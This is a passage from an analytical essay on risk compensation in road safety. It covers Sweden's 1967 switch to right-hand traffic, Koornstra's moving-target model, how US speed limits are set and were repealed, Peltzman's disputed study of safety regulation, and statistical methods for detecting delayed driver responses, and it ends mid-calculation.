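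The economist Felix Rösel estimated this benefit with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries whose accident figures resemble those of the country under study. Researchers normally choose the weights to match the years before an event, then measure how far the country departs from the average afterwards. Rösel instead matched Sweden to other European countries in the years after 1967, when all of them drove on the right in cars with the wheel on the left, and measured how much worse Sweden had done before. He concluded that driving on the right reduced the risk by about 30%. He told Popular Science that an earlier change could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966, and that the improvement was probably due to changing sides rather than to lower speeds. He also told the magazine that the old arrangement was a "one-third markup in risk", which strictly means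 that removing it cuts risk by a quarter.

A reduction of that size is hard to combine with a full return to normal within two years. If Sweden's deaths had gone back to where they would have been without the change, there would be no lasting benefit to find. The raw numbers could fit both views. Deaths rose again after 1967, but deaths per 100,000 cars kept falling. If driving on the right really saved 30%, a year with 1,077 deaths would have had

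1,077 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1,540

deaths under the old system, 17% more than in 1965. With traffic growing by 5% a year and nothing else changing, Sweden would have reached that number in a little over three years. So the dispute is about what would have happened if Swedes had stayed on the left, and a return to "trend" depends heavily on how somebody draws the trend.

Comparing Sweden with other countries answers this better than extending Sweden's own earlier trend, because cars, roads and medical care were changing everywhere. But Rösel's method was not designed to follow the benefit month by month, which is a weakness for the present question. It treats the years after 1967 as normal and attributes the earlier difference to the side of the road, so the estimate would also include the effect of any other lasting difference between Sweden before and after 1967, such as the rebuilt junctions. If the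 first, unusually careful months influenced the match, they would make the benefit look somewhat too large.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled if the change brought a lasting improvement in safety and also made people extra careful for a while. Deaths would then fall sharply and rise again, but stay below the level expected without the change. Christina Rudin-Brown, a researcher on behavioural adaptation, told Popular Science that drivers probably responded to the added safety partly by driving faster, which would explain why accidents did not fall further. Faster driving would then have offset part of the safety gain. Rösel's estimate is evidence against the complete offset that homeostasis requires.

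### Koornstra's moving target

In Wilde's theory, the target level of risk stays the same unless people's reasons for taking risks change. In *System theory and individual risk*, the Dutch road safety researcher Koornstra (1991) kept the feedback loop but let the accident rate change the target too. He drew on the psychology of adaptation, which holds that people judge things by comparison with what they are used to. Someone who has driven for years on safer roads will be alarmed by a level of danger that her parents thought normal.

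Koornstra also replaced the single target with a range of risk that people tolerate. The range comes from two opposing motives, fear and a taste for excitement and speed. Drivers don't react to changes in risk inside the range, so a small safety measure keeps its full benefit at first. After a while, people get used to the lower risk and the whole range moves down. A large measure takes risk below the range. Drivers then become less careful, but only until risk is back at the range's lower edge, which is slowly falling. They therefore offset only part of the benefit, and do so late, while casualties decline over a long period.

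Two equations show why a moving target leaves some of the benefit in place. They simplify Koornstra's theory by leaving out his range and the delay. Let r be the actual risk and g the risk that people accept:

dr/dt = k(g − r)

dg/dt = m(r − g)

Drivers bring the risk towards what they accept at rate k, while what they accept moves towards the actual risk at rate m. After a safety measure lowers r, the two meet somewhere in between:

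offset = k ÷ (k + m)

If k is 0.6 a year and m is 0.2, drivers eventually cancel 75% of the benefit, and the time constant τ is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 years. If m is zero, the target never moves and the offset is complete, as Wilde expects. In this model, the size of the offset depends on how quickly drivers' habits change relative to their ideas of what is acceptable. Drivers who compensate more slowly also compensate less, because their standards have more time to rise.

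Koornstra's best example with dates is the American Interstate system, where the speed limit fell from 70 to 55 mph after the oil crisis of 1974. The fatality rate dropped below its trend in 1974 and 1975, rose towards it from 1976 to 1978, and then followed it until 1986. Koornstra interprets this as a delay of about two years followed by partial compensation. He says the compensation took four years, but the rise he describes lasted only about half that long.

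The example supports Koornstra less than he claims. He calls the compensation partial because it stopped when the death rate returned to the steadily falling trend line on his graph. But if the death rate would have followed that line anyway, its return means that the whole benefit of the lower limit had gone. The compensation was partial only in comparison with the death rate of 1973. Because average speeds stayed low, Koornstra infers that drivers must have taken risks in some other way, but no measurements show what it was. Traffic also recovered from the oil crisis during those years, which could have brought different drivers and trips back onto the road.

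He did make a testable prediction with a specific time frame, which Wilde's theory lacks. After the speed limit rose to 65 mph in 1987, he expected the fatality rate to rise, then return to its falling trend by about 1991 or 1992.

Koornstra also tried to predict how the effects of 22 changes in traffic, from studded tyres to small cars, would compare with expectations. His predictions agreed well with the results overall, and Sweden's change to driving on the right was one of his successes. It was expected to make roads more dangerous but made them safer, which he explains by an increase in fear. However, he himself judged how much each change affected fear and excitement, and he already knew the results when he did so. This probably biased the predictions a good deal, though he admits only that it may have introduced some bias.

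The decline in deaths per kilometre over many decades is the strongest point in favour of a moving target, because a fixed target has serious difficulty explaining it. It does not show that drivers' standards caused the decline. Koornstra, in *A general system approach to collective and individual risk in road safety*, gives much of the credit to society, which builds safer roads and cars and improves its rules, usually some years after traffic has grown. He rejects the rival view that individual drivers learned from experience, partly because deaths fell faster than injuries. In his account, drivers also gradually go faster on better roads, which is a delayed reaction in the other direction. A national death rate combines all of these delays, so a slow decline is compatible with people's standards rising slowly, quickly or not at all.

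### Relaxing after a false alarm

Swedish drivers became less careful when they discovered that they had been too afraid, whereas a driver with better brakes may become less careful because she discovers that she is safer than before. In the equation for Wilde's loop, these are the same process with a different sign, but there are good reasons to expect them to happen at different speeds.

Sweden's change had no exposure lag, because everyone met the new system on the same morning and the campaign had made sure that they noticed it. Anti-lock brakes, by contrast, reached drivers over many years, and many of those drivers never found out what the brakes did.

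Drivers also had plenty of evidence to correct the mistake. Someone who expected chaos but drove to work thirty times without trouble had good reason to calm down, and newspapers were reporting the low accident figures. A driver with a safer car learns almost nothing from thirty uneventful trips, because her trips in the old car were just as uneventful.

Swedish drivers could also become less careful by going back to the speeds and gaps they had used for years, and they had good reason to, because being very careful is tiring. A driver who responds to real added safety has to try something new, such as following more closely than she ever has. But she may do so within minutes if she can feel what the car can do, as the drivers in Evans and Herman's experiment did after a few practice starts. So the Swedish figures are not even a reliable minimum for how long compensation takes.

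The Swedish figures help answer the narrower question of how long people stay on guard after a frightening change that everyone knows about. The answer may be weeks if measured by everyday collisions and perhaps one to two years if measured by deaths, but it is very uncertain how much of either effect was due to fear.

A Finnish experiment that Wilde cites in the ILO Encyclopaedia is closer to the case of added safety. Researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected highway, to make the road's edges easier to see at night, and left another 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and there was no sign of fewer accidents. The posts made driving easier without frightening anybody, and the random selection rules out most of the confounders in the Swedish case. Wilde reports only the overall result, but weekly speed measurements from the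 first night onwards could have shown how quickly drivers responded.

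## How speed limits and enforcement respond

The Finnish drivers sped up by choice, but drivers may also go faster because an authority lets them. For example, a driver who always keeps exactly to the speed limit might buy a safer car and drive it just as she drove the old one, so she offsets none of the benefit. If the state raises the limit from 65 to 70 mph some years later, perhaps because few people now die on that road, she will speed up with everyone else and lose part of the protection she paid for. Her neighbour, who drives a fifteen-year-old car, will also speed up and be less safe than before she bought hers.

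### The 85th-percentile rule

American states set general speed limits by law. If an authority wants a different limit on a particular stretch, engineers have to study the road first. For decades they have relied mostly on the 85th-percentile speed, which is the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed when traffic flows freely. The reasoning is that most people choose a sensible speed for the road, so the limit should restrain only the fastest few. This can let a small change in driving grow:

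1. Drivers in quieter cars with better brakes go a little faster.
2. Engineers measure speeds and find that the 85th-percentile speed has risen.
3. The authority raises the limit towards it.
4. Drivers who used to keep near the old limit now keep near the new one.
5. The next survey finds a higher 85th-percentile speed, and the authority may raise the limit again.

How far this goes depends on how much faster people drive when a limit rises. When Utah raised the limit on parts of its rural interstates from 75 to 80 mph, the researcher Hu found that cars went 3.1 mph faster on average, a little over 60% of the 5 mph increase. They also went 2.6 mph faster at three nearby places where the limit stayed at 75.

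Suppose a highway has a limit of 55 mph and an 85th-percentile speed of 55. Drivers get better cars, and the 85th-percentile speed rises to 60. After each survey, the authority sets the limit at the multiple of 5 nearest the 85th-percentile speed, and drivers raise their speed by 60% of every increase in the limit.

| Survey | Limit at the time | 85th-percentile speed | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
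| First | 55 mph | 60 mph | 60 mph |
| Second | 60 mph | 63 mph | 65 mph |
| Third | 65 mph | 66 mph | 65 mph |

The 85th-percentile speed ends up 11 mph higher than before the better cars arrived. Drivers added 5 mph on their own, and the two increases in the speed limit added the other 6. If engineers survey the road every five years, the second increase comes five years after the first, when most drivers have long been used to their cars.

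Rounding stops the process here. If the authority always set the limit at exactly the measured speed, the total rise would be

g + bg + b²g + … = g ÷ (1 − b)

where g is the drivers' own increase and b is the share of a higher limit that they use. With g = 5 and b = 0.6, this comes to 12.5 mph. If drivers used the whole of every increase, the process would never settle. An authority that always rounds down would stop at 60 mph in the example, so the rule does not have to lead to repeated increases.

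Texas raised the limit on 45 miles of State Highway 130 from 70 to 75 mph in 2011 and to 80 a year later, under procedures that emphasise the 85th-percentile speed. That resembles the example, but the second increase doesn't prove that drivers had responded to the first. Supporters of higher limits often argue that the increases only bring the law into line with how people already drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety replies in *Speed limit increases are tied to 37,000 deaths over 25 years* that drivers then go even faster.

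### What changed in 2023

The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) is the American national standard for road signs, signals and markings. The 2009 edition required engineers to analyse the speeds of free-flowing traffic and recommended a limit within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed. The Federal Highway Administration says in the Federal Register (2023) that it never required authorities to set the limit at that speed.

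In its December 2023 edition, the agency requires engineers to consider the road's surroundings. Drivers' speeds are now one of six recommended factors, along with the roadway environment, the road's physical characteristics, its geographic context, its crash record and past speed trends. On urban and suburban main roads, engineers should not rely on the 85th-percentile speed without considering the other factors.

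One new passage deals with repeated increases. According to the text in *MUTCD Update #2 Speed Guide for Members* (2024), from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, engineers who find that the 85th-percentile speed has kept rising should consider redesigning the road or enforcing the existing limit. *Setting Speed Limits*, from ITE, a professional body of transport engineers, likewise recommends reviewing the road when drivers go too fast, rather than automatically raising the limit.

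The old advice to set limits within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed still applies to freeways, expressways and rural highways outside built-up areas, once engineers have considered the other factors. So the process in the example can continue on these roads. The agency also added the median speed to the recommended measurements because limits below it tend to produce too many violations, but the median also rises if everybody speeds up.

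The revision came long after federal accident investigators recommended removing the "within 5 mph" guidance in 2017, and states then had two years to adopt the new edition. *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025) gave engineers detailed instructions for the new kind of study only a year after the edition took effect. Some campaigners interviewed for Streetsblog's *Feds, Advocates Talk About What's In The New MUTCD (And What Isn't)!* (2023) feared that engineers would not fully use their new freedom.

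### The national limit and its repeal

By the 1960s most American states had maximum speed limits of 70 or 75 mph. In 1974 Congress imposed a national maximum of 55 mph to save fuel during the oil embargo. Every state complied within three months, according to Farmer's *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (2019).

A National Research Council committee estimated that the limit saved 3,000 to 5,000 lives in 1974 and was still saving 2,000 to 4,000 in 1983. If so, drivers had not offset the whole benefit after nine years. This conflicts with Koornstra's graph, which shows the Interstate fatality rate back on its trend by about 1978, though the committee's estimate was not limited to Interstates. Evans notes in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* that crashes and deaths may also have fallen on roads where the limit had not changed. Drivers could have got used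 to driving more slowly and done so on those roads too, but Evans does not confidently credit the limit because the oil crisis disrupted so much else.

In April 1987 Congress let states allow 65 mph on rural interstates, and 38 did so by the end of the year. Congress abolished the national limit in December 1995. Within a year, 13 states had raised their limits to 70 and another 10 to 75. Maryland and Oregon did not raise theirs to 70 until about 2016.

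Farmer compared yearly death rates per mile in every state from 1993 to 2017, adjusting for the general trend, unemployment, seat belt use and the share of young people. Each 5 mph increase in a state's highest limit was associated with a death rate 8.5% higher on interstates and freeways, give or take 3 percentage points, and 2.8% higher on other roads, give or take 2. He estimates that 36,760 more people died over the 25 years than if the highest limits had stayed at their 1993 levels. Before the repeal, safety campaigners warned that it could cause 6,400 more deaths a year, The Spokesman-Review reported. Farmer's estimate is below 2,000 for every year, so the campaigners' figure was probably more than three times too high.

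Nearly two thirds of the added deaths Farmer estimated were on roads other than interstates and freeways, where a state's highest limit usually does not apply. Drivers may have kept up their higher speeds when they moved onto these roads, as they seem to have done in Utah. But states also raised many lower limits, and he did not measure those increases separately. His estimate for interstates and freeways is therefore easier to interpret.

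The model is also little help with timing, because it gives each speed limit increase the same effect in every later year. Chang, Carter and Chen concluded that the extra deaths after 1987 stopped once drivers had had a year to learn. Koornstra had expected deaths to take until 1991 or 1992 to return to trend. NHTSA estimated almost 2,000 extra deaths from 1987 to 1990, but that total does not show how many came after the first year.

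The car in the earlier example cuts deaths by 20%. If that effect and Farmer's interstate figure simply multiply, one 5 mph increase in the speed limit leaves 0.80 × 1.085 = 0.868 of the original deaths.

| Increase in the limit | Deaths in safer cars | Deaths in old cars | Apparent f for safer cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% lower | No change | 0 |
| 5 mph | 13.2% lower | 8.5% higher | −0.34 |
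| 10 mph | 5.8% lower | 17.7% higher | −0.71 |
| 15 mph | 2.2% higher | 27.7% higher | −1.11 |

Three increases would more than cancel the benefit, even if no driver had become any more willing to take risks.

### Did safer cars cause the increases?

The table doesn't show why legislators raised the limits. To call the increases a delayed response to safer cars, we need some evidence that legislators made them because driving had become safer.

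The reasons people gave in 1995 were mostly different. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that drivers were "creeping along at 55 mph" on roads built for 65 or more, and that the 1974 law had deprived states of their historic right to set their own limits. One senator answered in the Congressional Record (1995) that even if engineers had designed interstates for 70 mph, "people are not designed to survive crashes at that speed". The senator also claimed that a crash is twice as severe at 65 mph as at 55, and four times as severe at 75. Those figures are too high, because crash energy rises with the square of speed and is about 40% greater at 65 mph and 86% greater at 75. In a House debate that September (Congressional Record, 1995), a speaker cited the American Trucking Associations, which wanted to keep the 55 mph limit because it saved fuel and lives and reduced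 wear on trucks.

None of these arguments depends on cars having become safer. The claim about road design applied just as well in 1974, when many of the same roads already had higher limits. Saving time also mattered, though the savings are small. Farmer calculates that driving 70 mph instead of 65 saves at most 6.6 minutes per 100 miles. The need to save fuel explains the 1974 limit better than it explains the repeal, but the end of the oil embargo had removed the original reason for driving slowly.

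The House voted 313 to 112 against keeping the national limit, and the Senate approved the final bill 80 to 16, according to Vote Smart. Nine states already had laws ready to raise their limits as soon as the repeal took effect, but this does not show why they wanted higher limits.

Safer cars may still have helped raise speed limits. Drivers who felt safe at 70 mph would have resented the 55 mph limit more, and legislators could relax it more easily while death rates were falling. This is most plausible for the seven states that now allow 80 mph or more, since most states' limits were no higher than 75 in the 1960s. However, these are mainly western states with long, empty roads, and Nevada had no posted limit for years before 1974.

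On this evidence, the repeal looks mainly like a return to older limits, with safer cars at most a contributing cause. A useful test would be whether the states where deaths fell most were the first to raise their limits. Farmer's analysis can't be used for this because he estimated the effect of limits on deaths, not the reverse.

### Safety that people would have bought anyway

A safety rule can also achieve less than engineers expect because it replaces protection that people would have chosen anyway. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) compared regulation with what the market would have provided, rather than with a world in which cars never improved.

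Suppose the government requires a feature that cuts deaths by 20%. If 40% of buyers would have paid for it anyway, the rule adds it to only 60% of new cars and cuts deaths in new cars by 12%. An analyst who expected 20% would calculate f = −0.4 and might blame drivers, even though nobody drives differently.

The mistake can also look like a time lag. As the feature becomes cheaper, more people would have bought it without the rule. If their share rises from 10% in the first year to 70% in the tenth, the rule's own contribution falls from 18% to 6%. An analyst could easily mistake this decline for growing carelessness, even though the feature still protects everyone who has it.

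Drivers may also respond to a required safety feature by taking less care, which is ordinary risk compensation. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, looked for the combined effect of both responses in death rates from 2,627 American counties in 1970 and 1980. He found no significant effect of safety-device rules and took this as some support for offsetting. But the data may have been too weak to show an effect, and the result doesn't separate careless driving from displaced purchases. The data also cover only two years, a decade apart, so they can't show how long either response took.

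### When the police move elsewhere

Enforcement can shift in the same way. Lave and Elias suggested that the higher speed limits of 1987 let police move from patrolling safe interstates to patrolling more dangerous roads. Across all roads, they found that the risk of death was 3 to 5% lower. Lund and Rauch replied that rural interstates account for so few of a state's deaths that an increase there could go unnoticed in the total.

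If rural interstates account for 5% of a state's road deaths, and deaths there rose by 19%, as Baum, Wells and Lund estimated, that increase alone would raise the state's total by just under 1%, which is very hard to detect. For the total to fall by 4% instead, deaths on all other roads would have to fall by about 5%, which is a lot to expect from the patrols that used to watch the interstates.

Farmer later found that deaths on other roads rose along with the highest limit, which is evidence against Lave and Elias's conclusion. This doesn't refute their conclusion for 1987, when Congress had let states raise limits only on rural interstates, because many states raised other limits too after 1995. Police commanders can reassign patrols within days, so any shift in patrols could have happened much faster than a change in the law. Dating it would require records of patrol hours on each type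 of road.

Enforcement also affects how much a limit achieves. In Keeler's 1970 data, lower limits reduced deaths in densely populated counties but had no measurable benefit in rural ones. He suggests that rural drivers could evade the limits more easily or offset them by accelerating and cornering harder. He also suggests that differences in speed between cars may matter more than speed itself. He could not repeat the comparison for 1980 because the national limit had by then removed the variation between states.

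### Limits that went down

Authorities have also lowered speed limits while cars were becoming safer. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default limit on most roads in built-up areas from 30 to 20 mph. IIHS notes that more and more US states have allowed local governments to lower their speed limits.

A city can have good reason to lower its speed limits to protect pedestrians, even if drivers and passengers have never been safer, because stronger car bodies and airbags mainly protect the people inside. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of severe injury is 25% when hit by a car at 23 mph and 50% at 31 mph.

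The European Union has required speed assistance, which detects the limit and warns a driver who exceeds it, in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Drivers can override the system. The new limit in Wales applied to everyone from the same day, but the European requirement has a long exposure lag because it covers only new cars. If a country replaces one car in fifteen each year, only half its cars will have the system by about 2032, ignoring those fitted with it before July 2024. So even a warning that worked perfectly would at first have little effect on national death rates.

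These cases are evidence against any general rule that institutions offset the benefits of safer cars. When road deaths fall, officials may relax speed limits and enforcement, but the remaining deaths may also seem less acceptable, as in Koornstra's theory of a moving target.

### Quick to act, slow to decide

Drivers can respond within minutes to a change they feel, though some of their habits may still be changing a year later. Institutions can act almost as quickly once somebody has made the decision, but reaching it may take many years.

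| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| States adopt 55 mph after the 1974 law | Under three months |
| 38 states raise rural interstate limits after the 1987 law | About eight months |
| 23 states go to 70 or 75 mph after the 1995 repeal | Within a year |
| Officials revise the manual after the 2017 recommendation | Over six years, plus up to two for states to adopt it |
| Congress first relaxes the 1974 limit | 13 years |
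| Congress repeals it | 21 years |

The last two delays are measured from the original limit, not from an improvement in cars, so they show how slowly Congress can revise a limit rather than how long it takes to respond to added safety. Sweden raised its temporary limits within two months in 1967, but its authorities had announced beforehand that they would base the decision on the accident record.

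Officials can detect a safety benefit in a large country's death figures within months, even if no driver could learn of it from her own crashes. If nobody can feel the protection, legislators may therefore notice the benefit long before drivers do, and a higher speed limit may be the only way anyone ever compensates for it.

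## Detecting a delayed response in traffic data

A large country's death figures can show within months that a safety feature works, but they are a poor guide to how people who have the feature drive later on. If these drivers gradually take more risk, the national total will show it long after the first of them have changed, and many other things will have changed by then.

### How long a feature takes to spread

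The average American car or light truck was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). Americans registered just over 16 million new vehicles in 2024, about 5.5% of the 289 million on the road, and scrapped 4.5%. Cars also last longer now. SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing* cites official figures showing that the average age of American passenger cars, excluding light trucks, rose from 8.9 years in 2000 to 14.5 in 2025. Some countries replace their cars far more slowly. In Greece, new cars sold in 2025 equalled 2.1% of those in use, according to 4troxoi.gr's *Επίσημο*.

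The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) combines equipment lists for each model with registration records. Electronic stability control first appeared on 1995 models and became compulsory on new light vehicles in September 2011. By 2023 it was available on 80% of registered vehicles, and the institute expects 95% in 2034, 39 years after its introduction. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the car is about to hit something ahead, first appeared on 2006 models. It was standard on 78% of 2023 model lines, but only about 28% of the vehicles on the road had it. The institute expects 51% in 2028 and 95% in 2045, though the National Safety Council cites a newer forecast from the institute of 55% by 2029.

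The institute now expects stability control to take 39 years to reach 95%, five years longer than an older forecast in Automotive Fleet. Longer-lasting cars are a likely reason.

Researchers can also misjudge from these records which cars have a feature. In 2023, emergency braking was standard or optional on 36% of registered vehicles, but only 28% had it. A researcher who counts all of the 36% as equipped will misclassify more than a fifth of them, and will underestimate both the benefit of the feature and any response to it.

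### Averaging over owners at different stages

An example shows how gradual adoption hides the response. Suppose that 6% of the fleet gains a feature each year. Each owner drives as before for one year, then moves towards an offset of 50% with a time constant of two years. By the formula for f(t), with the sign reversed, an owner who has had the feature for a years has an offset of

o(a) = 0 during the first year

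o(a) = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−(a−1)/2)) after that

The same number of people get the feature every year, so after T years the owners' times since adoption lie evenly between 0 and T. The offset in the national total is the average of o(a) over that range:

average offset = (1/T) × ∫ o(a) da, from a = 1 to a = T

= (0.5/T) × [(T − 1) − 2(1 − e^(−(T−1)/2))]

After five years, this gives 0.1 × [4 − 2 × 0.865], or about 23%. The last column of the table assumes that the feature would cut deaths by 20% in cars that have it if nobody changed their behaviour, and that all cars travel the same distance.

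| Years since introduction | Cars with the feature | Offset among the first owners | Offset in the total | Fall in national deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 18% | 32% | 12% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 30% | 43% | 23% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 49% | 35% | 7.8% |
| 15 | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10.8% |

After five years, the total offset would be less than half its eventual size, although the first owners would have almost finished adjusting. Even after fifteen years, the average would be below its final level because recent buyers would still be adjusting.

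The offset doesn't depend on the 6%, so a country that replaced its cars at the Greek rate would have the same 12% offset after three years. But national deaths would have fallen by only 1.1%, which is much harder to measure.

The response would probably be slower in practice than in the example. Features usually spread slowly at first and then more quickly, so a larger share of owners are recent ones. If the number of new owners grew in proportion to the time since introduction, the offset in the total would be 14% after five years and 26% after ten. Used cars add to the delay, because a buyer who has never had the feature before starts adapting only after buying the car, however old it is.

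### Could drivers have offset everything by 1975?

The best-known claim of a complete offset was made while the regulations it concerned were still new. Peltzman used data from the years before regulation to project what the American death rate would have been without it, compared the projection with the actual rate, and found no benefit. Two accounts of this finding both describe a nearly complete offset but differ on the details. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls that the rules led to more accidents but less harmful ones, so the number of drivers killed stayed the same. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the finding as fewer deaths inside cars and more among pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists.

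Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the safety equipment that became compulsory in the mid to late 1960s, including seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. The federal requirement for seat belts dates from 1968, so when Peltzman's study appeared in 1975, the first cars built under that requirement had been on the road for at most seven years.

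Suppose each driver would eventually have offset the whole benefit, with the example's one-year delay and two-year time constant. The offset in the total would then have been 59% in the seventh year and about 40% over all seven years. For the seven-year figure to reach 100%, drivers' eventual offset would have had to be two and a half times the benefit, which would make the regulated cars far more dangerous than the old ones. A nearly complete offset so soon therefore requires drivers to have responded almost as soon as they got the car.

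Drivers can respond that fast to a change they can feel, as they did to stronger acceleration in Evans and Herman's experiment. But they can't feel how a steering column will behave in a crash, and seat belts protect only people who wear them. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that only 19% of Americans wore one as late as 1985. Some states required belts before the federal government did, so some drivers had longer to adapt. That extra time makes Peltzman's case a little stronger, but hardly strong enough.

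An error in the projection is a simpler explanation. In the example, a feature with no offset lowers national deaths by a further 1.2 percentage points each year. If the projected death rate falls 1.2 points a year too fast, the estimate will show no benefit, which looks like a complete offset.

Errors of that size are easy to make. In *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*, Brüde and Elvik (2015) fitted trends to the years before road deaths peaked in six countries and extended them forward. For Sweden, the trend predicted 134 deaths in 2012, but 286 people died. For the United States and Britain, the trends did not predict that deaths would ever stop rising. The American death rate per mile fell by 1.9% a year from 1948 to 1972 and by 3.3% a year afterwards.

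Even within the earlier period, the choice of base years could hide the entire benefit of the feature in the example or more than double it. The figures Brüde and Elvik list imply a fall of about 3.7% a year from 1948 to 1958, so the decline must have been much slower after that. Extending the faster trend for seven years gives a death rate 12% lower than extending the 1.9% trend. Without any offset, the feature would have cut national deaths by only 8.4% by the seventh year.

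The assumed shape of the trend matters too. If a death rate falls from 7 to 5 over twenty years, a straight line puts it at 4.3 seven years later, while a constant percentage decline puts it at 4.44. The difference is about 3%, more than a third of the 8.4%. Peltzman used more information than a simple trend, but *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, which appeared with his reply, reconstructed his equations and found them unstable. It also found that his comparisons between places disagreed with his comparisons over time on important factors.

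Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the idea that people offset some of the benefit of regulation, and thinks the remaining dispute is about how much they offset.

### Later estimates of the same rules

Besides criticising the projection, Robertson analysed 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), allowing for each vehicle's type and age and the rules that applied to it. Comparing vehicles in the same years removes most of the need to guess what would have happened without regulation. He estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years, or about 9,250 a year. For comparison, American road deaths peaked at 55,600 in 1972.

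The regulated cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If their drivers had become more reckless, these collisions should have become more common, since padded dashboards don't protect pedestrians. The result could still reflect differences between the owners of newer and older cars.

Crandall and Graham's offset was also much smaller than Peltzman's. Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, called the offset "quantitatively important" but could not estimate it precisely, and their results depended markedly on the mathematical form of their equation. They also predicted that compulsory restraints and higher speed limits would together do little to reduce deaths. That prediction is weak evidence of the offset's size, because higher limits should add deaths even if nobody responds to the restraints.

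If drivers had been compensating slowly, the later studies should have found a larger offset than Peltzman did. Robertson's data start seven years after the 1968 requirement, when many owners would have had time to adjust, yet he found a large benefit. Peltzman and Robertson could both be right if compensation was nearly complete at first and then mostly disappeared, but nobody has shown that this happened. Peltzman's estimate was more likely too high. Chirinko and Harper's result is a reason not to conclude that the offset was zero.

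### Designs that can show a delay

A before-and-after comparison subtracts the average number of deaths before a measure from the average afterwards. The result is a single number that combines the first year after the measure with the last, and includes the effects of everything else that changed as if the measure had caused them. The method works best for a sudden change that is complete within a few weeks, and badly for a feature that takes decades to spread.

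An interrupted time series fits a trend to the earlier years and tests whether the level or slope changes when the measure starts:

deaths = A + B × time + C × (1 after the start, 0 before) + D × (years since the start)

C is a sudden jump and D a change in slope. A belt law might produce a jump, but a feature that enters the fleet gradually should mainly change the slope. If owners then compensate, the slope changes again. In the example,

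yearly growth in the benefit = 1.2 points × (1 − offset among the first owners)

The growth slows from 1.2 points in the first year to about 0.6 by the tenth, so a researcher could in principle infer the response of individual drivers from the national curve. The slowdown is hard to detect, however, because in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year it amounts to only about 240 deaths. Chance alone gives the year-to-year change in deaths a standard deviation of about 280, and a recession can easily have a larger effect than that.

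A distributed-lag model tries to estimate the effect separately for each year of ownership. It relates this year's deaths to the share of the fleet that gained the feature this year, the share that gained it last year, and so on:

change in deaths = β₀ × (new owners this year) + β₁ × (new owners last year) + β₂ × (new owners two years ago) + …

In the example, the feature cuts an owner's risk by 20% in the first year, 17.9% on average in the second and 14.8% in the third. A model with enough data would recover these numbers. But when 6% of the fleet gains the feature every year, the terms on the right are all equal once they have started. The model can then separate their effects only by the year in which each term first appears, so it has very little information for estimating the effect in the third year of ownership.

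Uneven sales would help. The Highway Loss Data Institute reports that new registrations in the United States fell by 22% in 2020 and rose by 23% in 2021, so relatively few owners started in 2020. But the pandemic that caused the dip also changed how much and how fast people drove. Researchers often deal with the problem by assuming that the effects follow a smooth curve. This makes the estimates more precise, but a model whose curve can only level off can't detect a response that fades.

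The most direct approach is to group people by how long they have had the feature and compare each group with similar people who don't have it, over the same months. However, early buyers may differ from later ones. Winston and colleagues knew when individual drivers switched cars, but their data included too few injuries for this comparison.

States adopted seat belt laws at different times. New York passed the first, and 49 states had one by 1995, so researchers can compare states in the third year of a law with states that had none yet in the same calendar year. Maheshri and Winston consider studies of this kind the most credible in the field, but the roughly 10% reduction in deaths that they cite is an overall figure and doesn't show how the effect changed over time.

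Slow compensation can distort these comparisons too. Suppose state A passes a law three years before state B, everyone obeys immediately, and drivers respond as in the example. Two years after B's law, B's deaths are 16.1% lower than they would have been without it. Over the same two years, A's drivers are still becoming less careful, which raises A's deaths by 2.3 points. A researcher who uses A to represent normal conditions will attribute an 18.4% reduction to B's law and estimate the offset at 8% instead of 20%. Comparing B only with states that have not yet passed a law avoids this error, but is impossible once every state has passed one.

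### Why used-car buyers are useful

When someone has kept a new car for five years, she is five years older, she has had its safety features for five years, and the car has five years of wear. If her risk has risen, the reason could be any of these or something else that changed over the same period.

More data on first owners won't solve the problem, because

age of the car = calendar year − model year

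and for a first owner, time since purchase equals the age of the car. Suppose that risk rises by 1% for every year of ownership. The same numbers would result if drivers never changed, but roads became 1% more dangerous each year and each new model year was 1% safer than the last. No statistical method can choose between these explanations without some outside assumption.

The data can still show a change in how fast risk rises. If risk stays level for a year, rises for three and then levels off again, and this happens at the same point of ownership for every model year, steady trends in roads and cars can't produce the pattern. Wear might, but it seems less likely to stop raising risk after four years. A slow response that is still growing when a study ends is the hardest kind to identify, because the rise in risk looks almost like a straight line.

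Used-car sales help separate the effect of the owner's experience from that of the car's age. Suppose two identical cars from the same model year are both five years old. One is still with its first owner, whose offset in the example is 43%. The other was just sold to someone who had never had the feature, so her offset is zero. The cars and the calendar year are the same, so only the people and their experience differ. The feature cuts deaths by 11.4% for the first owner and 20% for the new one.

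If it has the same effect on crashes as on deaths, a study would need about

μ = 2.80² × (0.886 + 0.80) ÷ (0.886 − 0.80)² ≈ 1,800

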